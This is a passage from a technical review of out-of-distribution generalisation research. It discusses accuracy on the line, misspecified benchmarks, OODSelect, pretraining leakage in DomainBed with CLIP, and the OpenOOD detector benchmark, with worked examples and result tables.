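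The linear trend also did not hold in some of the experiments. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on the test hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced R² to 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, R² was 0.93, which is consistent with the mathematical model. Models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the same line as the others on FMoW but formed a different line on iWildCam, perhaps because ImageNet contains more camera angles than the images from the training cameras.

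### Rankings of models and rankings of methods

Besides the rebuilt ImageNet and ImageNot, Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 study that tested models on new tasks rather than on new data for the same task. Kornblith and colleagues evaluated 16 ImageNet models on other image tasks, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that the models kept almost exactly the same order as on ImageNet. The order also held on LAIONet, another alternative to ImageNet, despite large drops in accuracy. The order is largely stable across different ways of scoring ImageNet too, although the gains between models shrink when experts allow several correct labels per image.

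These are mostly collections of everyday photographs. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical tasks, such as classifying images from wildlife cameras and satellites. On several of these, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. For some tasks, altering the training images helped even where a newer network design did not. So model rankings transfer less well when a task uses different kinds of images from those in ImageNet.

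Even where these rankings hold, they rank models rather than robustness methods. A line fitted to models with widely different accuracies is little help in ordering fourteen methods that all start from the same ResNet-50 and finish within a few points of one another. The line also does not measure what a robustness method is supposed to add. If a method only raises ID accuracy, and OOD accuracy rises with it along the line, more training data might have done the same. A method adds robustness when it lifts a model above the line, to a higher OOD accuracy than other models with the same ID accuracy. Researchers call this height above the line effective robustness, and the results on ImageNet rankings do not imply that the order of methods by effective robustness carries over between tasks.

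### When using the shortcut pays off

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy on the line arises because the benchmarks are flawed, whereas another reading is that harmful shortcuts are rare. A benchmark for robustness to shortcuts is well specified if a model that ignores the shortcut does better on the new data than one that uses it. It is misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still generalise well.

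A small calculation shows how easily a benchmark can be misspecified. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels using two signals, one from the animal's shape and one from the background. In training, each signal averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only shape is Φ(1) = 84.1% accurate, and one that adds the two signals is Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% accurate. In the new domain, the shape signal stays the same but the background signal averages m for cows and −m for camels, so the second classifier's accuracy becomes Φ((1 + m)/√2).

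| Background signal in the new domain (m) | Shape only (%) | Shape and background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.7 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| 0.2 | 84.1 | 80.2 |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1 | 50.0 |

The two classifiers tie at m ≈ 0.41, so the background can lose more than half its strength before using it becomes a mistake. This matches the condition in Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo's workshop paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), which requires the misleading correlation to reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new domain. Changing the hospital or camera does not necessarily reverse the correlation or weaken it enough.

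The main theorem of Salaudeen and colleagues gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. The cow example shows why, using a range of classifiers that give the background anything from no weight to the same weight as shape. As that weight increases, ID accuracy rises from 84.1% to 92.1%. If the background reverses, OOD accuracy falls from 84.1% to 50% over the same range, so the classifiers with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

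Looking for a line is not enough to test a dataset for this, because the result depends on which models the researcher tests. Suppose all the classifiers give the background half the weight of shape, and differ only in how clearly they pick up both signals. A good one scores 91.0% on familiar data and 67.3% after the reversal. One that receives both signals at half strength scores 74.9% and 58.8%. These two lie on a rising line, although the reversed background hurts both. A positive line is good evidence of misspecification only if the models vary in how much they use the shortcut. Nor does the absence of a line prove that a benchmark is well specified, since Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 weakened the line even though no shortcut had been reversed.

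Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still displayed accuracy on the line and only a few were well specified. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit covered image datasets from both DomainBed and WILDS. A team including some of the same researchers later measured the correlation between rescaled ID and OOD accuracy for individual datasets. It was 0.81 for PACS with sketches hidden, 0.89 for one camera location in TerraIncognita and 0.95 for one source of photographs in VLCS. All three fail by this test, but Colored MNIST passes when the reversed domain is hidden.

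This offers a new explanation for ERM's strength in DomainBed. With m = 0.7, a method that removed the background completely, as intended, would score 4.4 points below ERM. If so, a low rank for IRM on PACS would be weak evidence about its ability to remove shortcuts. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If misspecified datasets were the only reason the specialised methods fail to beat ERM, those methods should beat it wherever shortcuts do change. CORAL and MMD do so on Spawrious, but IRM does not, and in OoD-Bench only one of fifteen methods clearly beat ERM on either of the two photographic datasets with correlation shift.

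### OODSelect: looking inside the test set

An average over a whole test set can hide pictures on which the better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a search procedure called OODSelect to find them. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded, for every model and every OOD example, whether the model's answer was right. OODSelect then looks for a subset of S examples on which OOD accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. Since there are far too many subsets to check one by one, it gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and minimises

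corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(s)) + λ(S − Σ s_j)²

by gradient descent. Here acc_OOD(s) is each model's accuracy on the weighted examples, and the second term keeps the size of the subset near S.

To see what the search does, suppose three models with ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% are tested on six new pictures. The weakest model gets pictures 1 and 2 right, the middle one gets 1, 3 and 4, and the strongest gets 3, 4, 5 and 6. Models with higher ID accuracy get more pictures right over all six, but fewer right on pictures 1 and 2 alone.

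For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower, with the results on models not used in the search. The chest X-ray task is to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and the new data comes from a hospital that supplied no training images. In the last column, the subset consists of the examples that models most often got wrong.

| New data | Correlation, all examples | Largest inverse subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset | Correlation on the hardest examples, same number |
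|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
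| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

(Neither Camelyon17 hospital is the official WILDS test hospital, which supplies 85,054 patches. That may be why the correlations over all patches are so high here, when Miller and colleagues found no line.)

With so many possible subsets, a search could find one with an inverse correlation just by fitting the peculiarities of particular models. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore searched using 60% of the models, tuned on another 20% and measured the correlations on the rest. They also repeated the test with entirely different network families in the two groups. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusion held. Random subsets of the same sizes had correlations between 0.79 and 0.99, so taking fewer examples does not by itself produce the effect.

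The control for plain difficulty is convincing for the X-rays and for CivilComments, where the hardest examples have strongly positive correlations at the same subset size. It is weak for VLCS, where the correlations of −0.33 and −0.23 both have standard errors of almost 0.2. The two explanations are easier to tell apart on smaller subsets. On 100 VLCS photographs, the correlation is −0.82 for OODSelect and −0.22 for the hardest examples.

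A few models with extreme accuracies can produce a negative correlation on their own, so Salaudeen and colleagues also computed rank correlations, which depend only on the models' order. They report that their conclusions remain unchanged. But in their own figures, the rank correlations on the largest subsets of PACS and hospital 5 are positive, which contradicts this. The two measures agree on a subset of 15,000 patches from hospital 5, about a tenth of the total, but on PACS they agree only on a subset of 20 sketches.

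The 55,000 X-rays are 77% of the new data, but shortcuts do not necessarily mislead models on 77% of patients, because an inverse subset can include images on which better models do better. In the toy case, better models do better on picture 3, but adding it to pictures 1 and 2 leaves the strongest model behind the other two, so half the pictures form an inverse subset. OODSelect can enlarge its subsets in the same way. A correlation also does not measure how much accuracy the better models lose. If an improved model lost 1 point on the 77% and gained 20 points on the rest, it would be almost 4 points better overall.

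It is harder to establish whether shortcuts cause the pattern. Mislabelled examples could also produce it, since a better model would more often give the true answer and be marked wrong. For the X-rays, there is some evidence of a medical cause. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The selected images contain more of these patients than the full set does (68% against 61% for one category). The proportion of images labelled "no finding" is nearly the same in both, so a change in the balance of the two labels does not explain the pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues give no comparable description of what the selected tissue patches share.

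### Inverse correlations that earlier studies missed

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that out-of-distribution accuracy can fall as in-distribution accuracy rises, even without selecting test examples. Their main case is Camelyon17 with its official test hospital. They took ten networks that the makers of WILDS had trained with different random seeds and retrained only the final layer of each, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They then trained another 24,000 with a penalty that pushes classifiers trained together to rely on different features.

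For each network, the classifiers' ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions as training length changed. The penalty widened the range of accuracies and made it clearer that OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, this pattern disappeared, leaving similar ID accuracies and widely scattered OOD accuracies. Earlier studies had mostly compared different network designs at the end of training. Different designs often learn similar features, so such a comparison can miss models with somewhat lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy.

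Inverse correlations also appeared on four of five further datasets. One contains abstracts of research papers from different periods, which a language model sorts into 172 subject categories. Another is Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds, scored by accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Waterbirds was designed to test for shortcuts, so it provides little evidence of how common they are in practice, but the abstracts and the tissue images come from real sources.

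When OOD accuracy falls as training-domain accuracy rises, selecting models by training-domain validation rules out those that would do best in the new domain, as happened with IRM on Colored MNIST. Teney and colleagues don't offer an alternative, and acknowledge that the field has no reliable way to identify models with high OOD accuracy.

### Predicting accuracy on unlabelled data

Someone who cannot rely on the line might try to estimate OOD accuracy from unlabelled images of the new domain. If a classifier is 90% accurate on familiar images, one method, average thresholded confidence, finds the level that the classifier's confidence exceeds on 90% of those images. If its confidence exceeds that level on only 75% of the new images, the method predicts 75% accuracy.

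Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such predictors on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They mainly checked whether the predicted scores ranked performance in the right order. Most predictors worked well on synthetic corruptions, such as added noise or blur, but generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations, backgrounds or groups of people. Earlier papers on these predictors had used synthetic corruptions more than any other kind of shift, though only four of the 29 datasets consist of them. The usual tests were therefore too narrow to show that success on these simple tasks did not carry over to natural shifts.

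A classifier's confidence probably predicts some failures better than others. Blurring a photograph of a cow can lower the classifier's confidence. But if the classifier has learned to associate sand with camels, it may confidently misclassify a sharp photograph of a cow on sand, and a predictor based on confidence would count that answer as correct.

### Are harmful shortcuts rare in practice?

Defenders of ERM can reply that the benchmarks show few harmful shortcuts because the world contains few. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) supports part of this reply with a simulation of two linear models, one using only a feature that causes the outcome and the other also using features that do not cause it. The second model predicts better in the new domain when the additional features keep their relation to the outcome, but worse when that relation reverses.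 The paper also reports that this relation hardly changed between domains in the datasets Nastl and Hardt studied in 2024. On such data, it makes sense to use every feature that improves prediction, as ERM does.

FMoW and iWildCam show the same pattern. Koh and colleagues chose both datasets because a change of time or place lowers accuracy substantially, yet models that were more accurate on familiar data were still more accurate on new data. For someone who wants the highest average accuracy under this kind of shift, ERM's success is real and not an artefact of bad benchmarks.

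But no one has drawn a random sample of the situations in which people use classifiers, so the frequency of harmful shortcuts is unknown. Averages can also miss the cases that matter most. Stanford HAI describes a classifier for collapsed lungs whose training images often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. A classifier that looks for the tube can do well at any hospital that X-rays many treated patients, yet miss the untreated ones, who need the diagnosis. Salaudeen and colleagues likewise argue that a correlation can be spurious even if it holds on average in the new data.

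Salaudeen and colleagues recommend prioritising benchmarks without accuracy on the line. That makes sense for a hospital worried about chest tubes, which needs to know how a method behaves when the shortcut breaks, however rarely that happens. The hospital would still have to test candidate methods on X-rays of patients without tubes, because rankings differ even among benchmarks for shortcuts. The recommendation would be poor advice for choosing a general-purpose method, because a suite of only reversed shortcuts would favour methods that discard useful features.

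## DomainBed after CLIP: separating the method from the pretraining

DomainBed holds out a domain only during the last stage of training. If the pretraining images included sketches, a test on held-out sketches partly measures what the network learned before any domain generalisation method was applied.

This was a small worry while the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which is almost entirely photographs. But CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned web images, including many drawings. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues counted the sketches, paintings and graphics, which they call "renditions", in LAION-400M, a similar public collection. They removed near-duplicates, leaving about 200 million images, then labelled 19,000 by hand and trained classifiers to find the other renditions. By their strictest count, renditions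 make up at least 7.9% of the remaining images, or about 16 million, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on two sets of 57 million images, one a random sample of the collection and the other only photographs. On test photographs, the two models scored about the same, at 37.6% and 36.9%. On seven test sets of renditions, the random-sample model scored 40.7% and the photographs-only model 22.0%. Nearly half of the random-sample model's score on renditions therefore depended on having seen pictures of that general kind in training.

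Training on photographs alone is a harsh test, since domain generalisation normally allows several training domains. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) added other styles to the photographs but left out the test style. Accuracy on sketches rose from 19.5% with photographs alone to 30.1% with four other styles, such as clip art and paintings. When the training data also included sketches of the tested classes, accuracy reached 44.3%. So a CLIP model does generalise to a new style, and does so better after training on more styles, but its score after training on sketches overstates this ability by about 14 points.

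### Leakage from ImageNet

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found signs of the same problem in DomainBed's original setup. They compared two ways of training with ERM. Linear probing freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new final layer, while fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. Fine-tuning should perform better if the network learns something useful about the hidden domain from the training domains.

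Linear probing loses on PACS sketches, by 45.9% to 77.1%, but is slightly ahead on PACS photographs and wins across the four OfficeHome domains by 67.9% to 65.5%. Yu and colleagues also measured how far each domain is from ImageNet. In OfficeHome, linear probing has its largest relative lead on everyday photographs, the closest domain, and loses only on clip art, the furthest. They conclude that scores on domains close to ImageNet come mostly from the pretraining.

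Yu and colleagues' first recommendation is to train from scratch or start from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels. With MoCo-v2, a self-supervised ResNet-50, fine-tuning beats linear probing on OfficeHome by 57.3% to 43.4%. They take this as a sign of less leakage. But MoCo-v2 learned from the same ImageNet photographs, and the gap could also arise because its features suit a linear classifier less well. A benchmark can also be easy for a model pretrained without labels. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier on features from a large DINOv3 network, also self-supervised, averages 95.4% on PACS.

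The second recommendation is to test every trained model on several hidden domains, because it is harder to tune settings to several domains at once. On three domains of NICO++, a larger dataset related to NICO, oracle selection raised accuracy by 1.26 points when researchers selected for one test domain at a time and by 0.72 points when they selected for all three together.

Yu and colleagues then reran ten methods. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets for six of them, with each one's rank among all ten in brackets. Fishr is designed to make the gradients vary equally in every training domain.

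| Method | Labelled ImageNet, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2 (4) | 65.2 (9) | 71.2 (9) |
| **ERM** | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |

Across all ten methods, Kendall's τ between the old ranking and the MoCo-v2 ranking is only 0.24. The two self-supervised rankings agree more closely, with a τ of 0.69. Only SWAD's lead holds in every ranking. RSC's rise is convincing with MoCo-v2, where it beats ERM by 2.2 points, but with the vision transformer it holds second place by only 0.2 points.

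Pretraining may not be the only cause of the changes. Most of the old scores come from DomainBed's published leaderboard, while the new runs used a smaller hyperparameter search and, on two datasets, held out two domains at a time. Yu and colleagues prefer the new rankings because they are closer to the ranking from networks trained from scratch, with rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.26 for the old ranking. With ten methods, though, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level.

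### The Alignment Hypothesis

Similar images in the pretraining data may not help if the model learned little from them. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, therefore measure how well the pretrained model already connects an image with its correct label. CLIP turns an image I into a vector f_I(I) and a text T into a vector f_T(T). For a sketch of a horse, T is "a photo of a horse", and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

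AlignmentScore(I, T) = f_I(I) · f_T(T) / (‖f_I(I)‖ ‖f_T(T)‖).

According to the Alignment Hypothesis, a model will do well on an image after fine-tuning if and only if this score was high before fine-tuning. Accuracy was close to zero on some of the lowest-scoring images and nearly perfect on high-scoring ones. The similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M was a much weaker predictor, even though Teterwak and colleagues found exact copies of some test images there. On PACS, accuracy was 97.2% for images with close neighbours and 95.6% for the others.

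Some of the alignment result is unsurprising, because the score uses the correct label and so comes close to measuring whether CLIP already classifies the image correctly. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled images does not remove the relationship, which is more informative.

Teterwak and colleagues used the score to split DomainBed's five real datasets. They discarded images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and the few above 0.40, which often had the label written in the picture. Of the remaining images, those above 0.21 form DomainBed-IP ("in-pretraining") and the rest form DomainBed-OOP ("out-of-pretraining"). The second name is slightly misleading, since similar images may well have been in the pretraining data. Teterwak and colleagues set the 0.21 cut-off where accuracy began to rise, so the split depends partly on the results.

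All the methods below start from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP pretrained on LAION-400M. They are then trained on the unsplit datasets. MPA averages the network's weights during training. VL2V-SD trains the network on a mixture of CLIP's own image and text outputs, and CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. The reference model in the last row was trained on 80% of every domain, including the target domain.

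| Average accuracy (%) | DomainBed-IP | DomainBed-OOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| VL2V-SD | 81.6 | 53.7 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Reference model | 91.0 | 75.8 |

ERM and CORAL, the two methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended, do worse than OpenCLIP without fine-tuning. The best methods all either keep the network close to its pretrained state or average its weights.

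CLIPood, from 2023, beats the older combination of MIRO and MPA by 0.6 points on DomainBed-IP but trails it by 0.1 on DomainBed-OOP. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that recent progress comes from images that CLIP already handled well. The evidence for this is weak. CLIPood is still the best single method on DomainBed-OOP, 3.4 points ahead of the next. Splitting the data also changes the scores far more than it changes the order of the twelve methods tested, which is nearly the same on both parts (τ = 0.82).

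On DomainBed-IP, the best methods beat the reference model on OfficeHome (91.4% to 88.5%) and PACS (98.1% to 97.8%), although they used no images from the target domain. But CLIPood also beats it on the OfficeHome images in DomainBed-OOP (63.9% to 61.9%). The reference model is therefore not a true upper limit, and beating it does not prove that a method relied on leaked data.

The low scores on DomainBed-OOP have several causes. CLIPood loses 27.6 points between the two parts. The reference model loses 15.2 even though it has trained on the images' domain, so the images themselves are harder. Many show small objects or crowded scenes, and some are still mislabelled. When both use MIRO with MPA, DINOv2, which learned without captions, does slightly worse than OpenCLIP on the same images (58.9% against 60.0% on OfficeHome).

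TerraIncognita also strongly affects the averages. The reference model scores 83.2% on its poorly aligned images, while no other method scores above 24.9%. Without this dataset, CLIPood's gap to the reference model on DomainBed-OOP shrinks from 18.7 points to 7.6. CLIPood's gain over OpenCLIP without fine-tuning is then only about half a point on DomainBed-IP, but more than 7 points on DomainBed-OOP. So the methods still do poorly on badly aligned images, but fine-tuning helps most on those images.

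The choice of pretrained network changes the ranking much more than the split does. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected results for the same methods on different networks. RISE ties for best among earlier methods on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with 68.3%. On CLIP it scores 71.5%, below linear probing at 75.7%. Across the five methods with complete results on both networks, including linear probing, τ between the two rankings is −0.1. RISE trains the network to imitate CLIP, so its ResNet-50 score depends on CLIP's training data even though the network was pretrained on ImageNet.

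Lyou and colleagues' method pulls the images of each class towards a fixed vector, CLIP's text vector for the class name. They also tested random vectors in place of CLIP's, which separates the method from CLIP's knowledge unusually well. With random vectors, the ResNet-50 still reached 76.6% on OfficeHome, against 79.0% with CLIP's vectors and 74.4% for the best earlier method, so nearly half of the improvement there did not depend on CLIP. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, random vectors reached only 36.4%, against 58.3% with CLIP's, so the meaning of the class names matters more when there are many classes to tell apart.

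### A harder test for CLIP

The DomainBed split still uses the old datasets. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, measured the distances between domains in several standard benchmarks and found that domains from the same benchmark cluster together. Holding out one domain may therefore leave similar ones in the training data.

Their alternative is to fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and test it on 33 datasets, including handwritten digits, wildlife photographs, car models, satellite images and tumour slides. They measure each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging two scores, one for how unfamiliar its images look and one for how much higher CLIP rates its class names than ImageNet's. Fine-tuning tended to help less on datasets further from ImageNet, with a correlation of −0.756 between distance and improvement. With the image score alone, the correlation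 was only −0.099.

This suggests that the test is mainly about new classes. Flowers, food and cars have some of the highest distance scores, yet their pictures are ordinary photographs. CLIP identifies the car model correctly 52.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 20.0% afterwards, presumably because fine-tuning erased some of what it had learned about cars. By the combined score, tumour slides are also closer to ImageNet (40.0) than difficult photographs of ImageNet's own classes are (43.9). CLIP's accuracy on the slides is 50%, the same as guessing.

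Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP unlearn DomainNet's styles. They trained it to produce features that did not distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing to train it on 595,000 captioned images. The table gives averages over the 33 datasets. CoOp keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns only a text prompt. CLIP-DCA, Son and colleagues' own method, trains the network to recognise styles and discourages its classifier from using them.

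| Average accuracy (%) | Original CLIP | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51.1 | 45.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| CoOp | 52.4 | 45.5 |
| CLIPood | 36.8 | 34.4 |
| CLIP-DCA | 55.2 | 52.1 |

CLIPood performed best overall on DomainBed in Teterwak and colleagues' comparison, but it is last here by a wide margin. The task is different, since most of the test classes are absent from the fine-tuning data, but CLIPood also drops to 86.7% on PACS photographs, where CLIP scores 99.5% without fine-tuning. Its default settings may have been a poor fit for this experiment.

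CLIP-DCA's 8.5-point lead after unlearning is also only partly due to the method, because CLIP-DCA trained on the captioned pictures as well as ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reaches 49.0%, so about 5 of the 8.5 points come from the extra data and about 3 from the method.

Much of what CLIP had learned about sketches probably survived the unlearning. Unlearning cut its accuracy on PACS sketches from 83.3% to 30.0%, but ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, which contains hardly any sketches, brought it back to 71.1%.

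### Which question each protocol answers

A practitioner could object that deployed systems are pretrained, so a test that removes the benefit of pretraining measures something nobody needs to know in practice. Teterwak and colleagues call CLIP pretraining the more realistic setting, and Yu and colleagues agree that anyone who only wants high accuracy should use the strongest pretrained weights available. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel of an image, describes preserving pretrained knowledge as the main aim of the newer methods, and by that standard relying on pretraining is not a flaw.

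Training from scratch can also make a benchmark uninformative. Teterwak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way with MPA, and it averaged 28.0% accuracy on DomainBed's real datasets, compared with 73.6% for MPA with CLIP. On PACS, the ResNet-50 reached 36.3%, while random guessing would give 14%. Yu and colleagues consider only DomainNet and NICO++ large enough for training from scratch.

The protocols are best understood as answers to different questions.

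| Protocol | Question |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch | How much can a method learn from the training domains alone? |
| Self-supervised pretraining, several hidden domains | Which method makes the best use of the training domains when the pretraining supplied no labels? |
| CLIP on all of DomainBed | How accurate are the pretrained model and the method together? |
| CLIP on DomainBed-OOP | Does the method help where the pretrained model is weak? |
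| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, 33 other datasets | How much of CLIP's general ability survives specialised training? |

Someone who wants to sort sketches should look at CLIP's results on all of DomainBed, because it doesn't matter to them whether the accuracy came from pretraining. A hospital with an unusual scanner can rely less on those results, since the web probably has few images like its own. DomainBed-OOP is closer to the hospital's situation, although results on TerraIncognita suggest that performance can vary greatly between specialised tasks.

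To attribute better results to a method, researchers have to compare it with others on the same pretrained network. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) finds that CLIP-based methods consistently outperform older ones, but it compares them across different networks, so the result mixes the effects of method and pretraining. Papers that keep DomainBed's ResNet-50, such as *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, make a fairer comparison but also keep the leakage that Yu and colleagues described.

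*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) freezes the pretrained network so that any difference must come from the training objective. In this setup, its new method beats recent competitors on PACS by about 2 points on average. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network with the photograph domain held out for testing, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. The advantage may disappear with fine-tuning, but methods rarely differ much on PACS photographs.

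## OpenOOD: comparing detectors from small images to ImageNet

OpenOOD measures whether a detector can flag images that fit none of the classifier's labels, whereas DomainBed and WILDS measure whether a classifier stays correct on new kinds of data. Most of OpenOOD's detectors are post-hoc: they compute a score from a trained classifier without changing its training. Researchers can therefore compare twenty of them on a single network.

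### How a classifier's output becomes a familiarity score

For each picture, a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_L into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The simplest detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the largest pᵢ as its familiarity score. The energy detector skips the probabilities and uses

S_energy(x) = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

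Suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs and horses, and receives a photograph of a rather cat-like dog and one of a car.

| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6, 8, 1 | 0.88 | 8.13 |
| Car | 0, 1, 4 | 0.94 | 4.07 |

MSP gives the car a higher familiarity score than the dog, while energy does the reverse. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. The dog's top probability is lower because it also looks a little like a cat. The energy score stays close to the largest logit, so it also reflects the overall level of the logits, which is higher for the dog. Energy can also fail, since both detectors would mistake a car with logits of 0, 0 and 9 for a familiar image.

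Other detectors use the features φ(x), the numbers from which the final layer computes the logits. The Mahalanobis detector takes the mean μ_c of the training features in each class c and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. It then measures how far a picture is from the nearest class:

S_Mahalanobis(x) = −min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less where the training pictures vary a lot. If two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a picture 2 units from the mean on only the first feature has a squared distance of 1, and one 2 units from the mean on only the second has a squared distance of 16. A later version, relative Mahalanobis, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training pictures.

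The nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It scales every feature vector to length 1, which gives z(x), and finds the k-th closest training picture, z₍k₎:

S_neighbour(x) = −‖z(x) − z₍k₎‖.

This requires storing the features of the training pictures and searching them for every new picture.

ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the logits, so that a single extreme value cannot cause an out-of-distribution picture to be scored as in-distribution. ASH sets most of the values in a late layer to zero and simplifies the rest. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of a picture's feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training features vary most. Outlier exposure, unlike all of these, changes the training. It adds pictures from other classes and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over its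 own classes for those pictures.

### Why the field needed a suite

Zhang and colleagues surveyed the test datasets used in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), who introduced the suite in *OpenOOD*, add that some papers reported only datasets on which their own method did well, and that some tests were so easy that scores exceeded 99%. Two popular test sets contained obvious resizing artefacts, which a detector could pick up without recognising anything in the picture. A third, ImageNet-O, understates MSP's performance because its pictures were chosen to fool a ResNet-50 with MSP. Researchers in a neighbouring field, open-set recognition, worked on essentially the same problem with their own datasets.

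Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tajwar and colleagues, who tested MSP, Mahalanobis and a third detector, ODIN, on pairings of three small datasets and found that none was consistently best. Standard datasets alone would therefore not have settled which detector was best.

The first version of OpenOOD had nine benchmarks. One tests the detection of defects in industrial parts, and four split the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown. The other four use a whole dataset (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet) as the familiar data and other datasets as the unfamiliar data. Yang and colleagues ran 35 methods from all the related fields, but they ran each method only once and did not run training methods on ImageNet.

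OpenOOD reports the surprising finding that scores are generally higher on ImageNet than on the CIFAR datasets. Its own table shows this only for far-OOD images, where 11 of the 13 post-hoc detectors score higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On near-OOD images, 10 of the 13 score lower on ImageNet.

### What version 1.5 changed

| Familiar data | Network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
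| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

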